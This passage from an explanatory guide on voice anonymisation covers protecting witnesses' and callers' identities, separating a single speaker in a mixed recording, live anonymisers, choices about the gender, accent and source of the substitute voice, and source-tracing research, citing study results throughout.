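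A generated pseudo-speaker can also serve as a stock voice. It doesn't belong to a performer, so nobody has to negotiate what it can be used to say, although it may resemble somebody's voice by chance.

### A witness interview from recording to release

Suppose a woman in a food factory tells a reporter that her supervisor has been faking hygiene records. Thirty women work there, and the supervisor has voicemails from most of them. The public doesn't know her voice, so the reporter has to hide her identity from her supervisor and colleagues.

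The reporter should give her a separate microphone so the software can process her speech alone, and record away from the factory because background sounds can also identify a place. Converting the audio on the reporter's own laptop is safer than using an online service, which would receive the unaltered voice. The reporter then transcribes the interview and cuts names, dates and any incident that only a few people saw.

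Voice conversion would keep the feeling in her voice but also her rhythm and accent, which the supervisor might recognise. A synthetic voice reading the transcript would hide her identity better, but might make her less believable.

Kang, Hughes and Roy (2024), in *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue*, tested this trade-off with ten true stories from recorded community discussions in the United States, on subjects such as police brutality and rent. Each of 1,500 listeners heard one story in the original voice, a converted voice or a synthetic reading of the transcript. Half were told that someone had altered the voice to protect the speaker. The listeners then answered 20 questions about their empathy and trust.

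| Version | Questions on which it differed from the original, listeners not told | Questions on which it differed, listeners told |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Synthetic reading | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Chance alone would produce about one difference in 20 comparisons. Each version had 250 listeners in each condition. If ratings vary by about a point from person to person, groups of that size would usually reveal a gap of a quarter of a point but could miss smaller ones. Conversion therefore did the speakers little harm. The synthetic reading made the speakers seem less trustworthy and authentic, and some listeners took its flat delivery as a sign that the story was made up. Telling listeners about the alteration raised the synthetic reading's scores for trust and authenticity, though they stayed below the original's. Falsely labelling the original voice as altered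 did it no measurable harm.

These listeners had no reason to doubt the speakers, who were telling stories about their siblings and accusing nobody. An audience may be more sceptical of an anonymous accusation. The reporter can help by saying that she has met the witness and checked her account, which also addresses any suspicion that somebody invented the witness with a speech generator. The clearly labelled synthetic reading is probably the better choice for this witness, because the people she fears know how she talks. In court, the judge can instead hear the original in private and release only the altered version.

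The reporter should then test the result. A colleague whom the witness trusts could listen to the converted voices of several women, including hers, and say whether any sounds familiar. The witness should also hear the final version, but her own confidence is weak evidence that it hides her. In a second study, Kang and colleagues played 21 university staff and students their own stories about work and asked each which of six groups, including supervisors and administrators, they would let hear the story. Three would let all six groups hear their original voice, and 13 would let all six hear an anonymised one. Participants thought conversion and the synthetic reading hid them equally well, although conversion leaves far more for a retrained attacker to use.

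Short extracts are safer than the whole interview, because attackers could link most speakers once they had five utterances. The reporter must also decide whether to keep the original as proof or delete it so that nobody can steal or demand it. The release is irreversible, so the witness should know that a method that protects her now may fail against future attackers.

### Converting one person in a conversation

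Call centres often want to hide the customer but leave the employee's voice alone. Tomashenko, Yamagishi and colleagues (2025), in *Target Speaker Anonymization in Multi-Speaker Recordings*, did this in three steps:

1. An extraction network uses a sample of the customer's voice to separate their speech from the mixture.
2. An anonymiser, here the prototype system described earlier, converts the separated speech.
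3. The program adds the converted speech back to what remains of the recording.

The test used 2,500 artificial mixtures in which two audiobook readers overlapped for 20% to 100% of the time. The word error rate (WER) was 6.0% when the anonymiser processed a speaker recorded alone, but 23.9% when it processed a speaker extracted from a mixture, even with the better of two extraction networks. The increase came mainly from traces of the other speaker, which added extra words. The final mixtures had a WER of 14.6%, compared with 5.0% before anonymisation.

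The equal error rate (EER) was about 37% against the 2024 attacker, slightly higher than for a speaker recorded alone, but the same anonymiser protected speakers much less well against the 2026 attacker. Extraction also creates a risk, because any of the customer's speech it misses stays in the recording in their real voice. Recording the two sides of a call on separate channels avoids most of these problems.

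Children's voices are harder to separate than adults'. In *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization*, Tushar, Miao and Tong (2026) found that intelligibility suffered most when two children talked at once, partly because their voices are alike and partly because the extraction network was trained on adult voices. A teacher who wants to share a classroom recording would do better to give the child a microphone than to rely on software to separate the voices afterwards.

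### Live conversion and identifying words

A caller to a helpline needs protection while speaking, so the system has to anonymise the voice without waiting for the end of the sentence. *Stream-Voice-Anon* (2026) reports delays as short as 180 milliseconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. *DarkStream* (2025) runs within a few hundred milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Kim and colleagues' LiveAnon takes between 340 and 500 milliseconds.

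None of these changes the words. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) describes a system that combines a live transcriber, a detector for names, places, dates, email addresses and family relations, and a synthetic voice that reads out the text. The system's delay is 717 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for enough speech to transcribe.

The table gives word errors, emotion scores (UAR, where guessing scores 25%) and EERs. The figures for the first three systems come from Kim and colleagues, who used the 2024 attacker.

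| System | WER | UAR | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 1.8% | 70% | 5% |
| *DarkStream* | 8.8% | 35% | 22% |
| *Stream-Voice-Anon*, one fixed voice | 4.5% | 40% | 16% |
| LiveAnon | 4.3% | 44% | 32% |
| Kacprzak and colleagues | 11.4% | 29% | 44–48% |

Against the 2026 attacker, LiveAnon's EER fell to 18%. Kacprzak and colleagues used a similar, stronger network, but they appear to have adapted it to speech from the 2024 contest's systems rather than from their own system, so their EERs may be too high. Their system still has an advantage over conversion because none of the original sound reaches the listener.

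The system's delay would be awkward in conversation, and it may grow because the synthetic speech typically lasted a third longer than the original. Thirty seconds of uninterrupted talk would take about 40 seconds to play, leaving the listener ten seconds behind unless pauses let the system catch up.

The detector also misses too much for anyone to rely on it alone. On simulated dialogues, the best version found 59% of the identifying details exactly. If a caller mentions five such details and the detector has a 59% chance of finding each one, it will catch all five about 7% of the time. It would probably do worse on real calls. On recorded voice commands, the detectors scored 83% to 88% with correct transcripts, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but only 48% to 55% with the live transcriber's output. A helpline could use the detector as a backup, but should still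 advise callers not to give their names.

### The gender of the substitute voice

In the 2026 VoicePrivacy Challenge, Miao and colleagues leave the gender of the pseudo-speaker open. The choice affects both privacy and how listeners understand the speaker.

| Policy | What the voice tells an attacker who knows the policy | Fidelity to the speaker | What listeners are likely to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
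| Keep the perceived gender | The speaker's perceived gender | Closest | Much what they would have inferred from the original |
| Always change it | The same, in reverse | Low | The wrong gender |
| Choose at random | Nothing about gender | Varies | The wrong gender about half the time |
| One voice for all | Nothing about gender | Low for most | That everyone is similar, or the same person |

If anonymised voices keep each speaker's gender, a female voice on a committee of two women and eight men narrows the possible speakers from ten to two. Always switching gender is no safer once people know the rule, because they can reverse it. Choosing voices at random or giving everyone the same voice hides gender in the voice itself, but the speaker's intonation or words may still reveal it. For example, a Spanish speaker might say she is *cansada*, the feminine form of "tired".

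Meyer and Vu suggest that legal and medical recordings should generally keep the speaker's gender, while a neutral or opposite-gender voice may be better at work, where it can reduce bias. The legal advice makes sense if gender is part of the testimony. Listeners would understand a woman's account of harassment by a male manager differently if they heard it in a man's voice. For anonymous feedback in a small office, choosing the voice's gender at random is better than always switching it.

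Speakers could also choose their own anonymised voices. Kang and colleagues offered their 21 speakers two female and two male voices. Choice respects people more than a fixed rule does, but it can reveal the speaker's gender. If nine out of ten people pick a voice of their own gender, then in a group with equal numbers of men and women, an attacker who guesses gender from the voice will be right 90% of the time. A service could explain this risk and offer a "choose for me" option.

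Voice conversion barely affected trust in that experiment, but listeners always heard a voice of the speaker's own gender, so the experiment didn't test whether changing the gender affects trust.

### How a converted voice changes the response

Speakers may want a different voice for reasons other than privacy. In Meyer and Vu's survey, 7% of participants wanted to hide attributes such as their gender or accent, and 10% said that anonymity would help them speak freely. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the *Walk a Mile in My Voice* experiments, which examined how changing accent and gender alters conversations with AI systems.

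In one study, 24 people asked an AI assistant prepared questions aloud, then heard it answer either their own voice or a version that software had converted to another accent and gender. In the other, 19 people only listened to recorded conversations. The researchers selected the answers in advance, some harmless and some potentially concerning, and assigned them at random.

For harmless answers, people who heard their own question in a converted voice gave higher ratings than those who only listened, averaging 3.5 against 3.1 for trust and 3.7 against 3.3 for acceptability on a five-point scale. They also reported moderately more empathy with people who have other voices. Some of the gap may come from taking part rather than from the voice conversion, since the other group only observed. Concerning answers produced no overall difference. In one scenario, an enquiry about renting a home,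 people who heard the converted voice found the answer much less acceptable, but this was one exploratory result from very few people.

Some participants concluded that the assistant was gentler with feminine voices or took masculine ones more seriously. The answers were assigned at random, so these remarks show how readily people attribute an answer to the voice and are not evidence that the assistant treated the voices differently.

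In a separate test for different treatment, researchers asked three speech models 40 questions in six accents, each in a male and a female synthetic voice. One model, LFMAudio2-1.5B, stayed closer to the question when an Eastern European voice was female (0.77 on a similarity scale) than when it was male (0.65). Qwen3-Omni was the most consistent. The rate of poor answers ranged from 15% to 33% across voices, but the differences weren't statistically significant. These scores measure only whether an answer stays on topic, so a relevant but condescending answer would score well.

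There is more reason for concern when the listeners are human. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cite studies in which landlords told callers with non-standard accents that a property was no longer available, then offered viewings to callers with standard accents. Converting their accents could get the rejected callers a viewing, but the landlords would be as prejudiced as before.

Hearing oneself in another voice may also affect the speaker. In *Digital Speech Makeup*, participants talked for a few dozen minutes while hearing their own speech converted to another voice almost in real time. This influenced both their sense that the speech was their own and their implicit bias. A helpline can avoid the effect by playing the converted voice only to the person at the other end.

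### A trans speaker, a regional accent and a stammer

"Keep the speaker's gender" is an ambiguous instruction for a trans woman whose voice some listeners hear as male. A system with an automatic gender classifier might give her a man's voice, which would misrepresent her and could embarrass her in front of her listeners. Software should ask which gender she wants instead of guessing. A clearly female voice may also hide her identity better than one that resembles her own if she is the only person in her workplace whose voice listeners find hard to classify as male or female. But if she is talking about trans rights, she may want listeners to hear that her voice doesn't fit their expectations, and she should be the one to decide whether that is worth the risk of being identified.

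Accent is harder to change, because it lies in the speech sounds, timing and melody that ordinary voice conversion tries to preserve. A Glaswegian's speech converted to a Londoner's voice will often still sound Glaswegian. Accent conversion, which King describes as a less common variant of voice conversion, has to alter those features too. Kang and colleagues suggest it for speakers whose accent would identify them, but warn that it could change how listeners perceive the story.

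Whether to remove an accent depends on how rare it is among the people who might be speaking. In the food factory, a Polish accent shared by three of the 30 women would let the supervisor narrow the list to three without any voice-comparison software. In a factory where most workers are Polish, the same accent would reveal little, and removing it would lose part of how the witness speaks while adding almost no protection.

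Meyer and Vu also suggest converting a strong accent into a more familiar one when the recipient might struggle to understand it. This could help in an emergency call. But making it the default in customer service would treat the speaker's accent as a fault and excuse everyone else from learning to understand it, so the conversion should stay off unless the speaker turns it on.

If a speaker stammers, voice conversion keeps the repetitions and pauses, which may identify them immediately. Having a synthetic voice read a transcript removes them. In the experiment with community stories, the synthetic readings averaged 61 seconds, compared with 90 for the originals, because the transcripts left out most pauses, repetitions and filler words. A witness to a theft may be glad to lose the stammer, but someone describing how an employer treated them because of it would lose part of the evidence.

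The software may also handle such speech badly, because most systems learn from typical adult voices. Tushar and colleagues found that a system trained on adults raised the word error rate from 27% to 42% on recordings of children aged six to ten with Mandarin-accented English. Further training on American children's speech helped with some collections but not this one, where the error rate was 43%. People with speech disorders may face similar problems. *Speech Anonymization*, a project at the University of Magdeburg, is developing methods for voices affected by age or illness. Until such methods have been tested on a particular disorder, a hospital would be safer sharing measurements, such as the length and number of pauses, than converted recordings of its patients.

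### Whose voices fill the pool

Kang and colleagues converted their stories into the voices of people from a research collection of 109 English speakers. Kim and colleagues give every speaker the voice of one person from the same collection. If a helpline did this, every caller would be heard describing their illness or debt in the voice of one volunteer, who once read sentences for researchers and probably never agreed to this use.

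A service could pay a few people to provide voices, tell them what sort of things their voices will say, and stop using a voice if its owner objects. It could also use invented voices. Tushar and colleagues built their pool from 16 synthetic childlike voices, made with commercial generators and checked by ear, so no child had to provide one. This still raises a consent problem for the people whose recordings the generators must have learned from, but no identifiable child will be heard saying a stranger's words.

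Another way is to use no substitute voice. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to produce any sound from which a speech-analysis network would extract the same content as from the original. Nobody can use it to imitate a chosen person, because it has no setting for a target voice. A speech recogniser had a word error rate of only 2.5% on the output, but the speech sounds robotic to people and scored 1.6 on an automatic quality rating. The EER was also only between 10% and 20%. The method may suit a research archive with controlled access, where the recordings are mostly analysed by software, but it would be a poor way to present a witness.

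A small pool of voices can also erase minority speech. For their synthetic readings, Kang and colleagues could choose only from 17 female and five male voices, all American-accented, although three of the ten speakers in the listening test did not have a General American accent. If every anonymous speaker sounds like a middle-class American, the public will hear fewer of the accents of people with reason to fear retaliation. The remedy is a wider pool from which the system draws accents at random, so that an attacker learns nothing about the speaker from the accent. Speakers who want their own accent heard could still opt to keep it.

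### Abusers and source tracing

The same tools can hide someone who makes threats, or an adult who poses as a teenager in a game's voice chat. Researchers have therefore developed source tracing, which tries to identify the original speaker behind converted speech. *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing* (2024) describes the usual approach, which is to convert many people's speech into many other voices and train a speaker verification network to identify the original speaker rather than the voice heard in the clip.

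*The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024* (2024) describes training data made with 16 conversion methods. For each clip of a target voice, the organisers converted speech from three people into that voice. A network that relied on the target voice would produce the same output for all three, so it has to learn from other information in the converted speech.

*Expose Your Disguise* (2026) presents a tracing system, TRIDENT, with two helper networks. One identifies the conversion method and the other captures the target voice's traits, which helps the main network isolate the source voice's traits. The paper reports good results on telephone audio and on languages not in the training data.

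Police could use such a system to choose between a few suspects, but a match alone would be weak evidence. A court would have more need of a measure of confidence in the match. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi, 2024) shows that an examiner with full access to the conversion system can give a degree of confidence for a claim about the source speaker.

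The methods used to trace abusers also work on whistleblowers. Miao and colleagues trained their 2026 attacker on 9,000 hours of converted speech from the tracing contest, so progress in catching abusers directly weakens everyone else's protection. No technical setting can make a voice traceable by the police but not by a vengeful employer with the same software and a few voicemails.

Developers can at least inform investigators before releasing an anonymiser. *V-Cloak* (2022), which presents a live anonymiser, describes a plan to give technical details to bodies that are legally allowed to analyse voices, and to wait 90 days after notifying them before releasing the code. This would give investigators time to prepare, but a whistleblower may fear some of those same bodies.

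Withholding anonymisation would do little to stop abusers, who can already use openly released voice conversion models. A platform that offers anonymised voice chat can deal with abusers without knowing what they really sound like. It can link each session to an account, let people report what they heard, and suspend the account.
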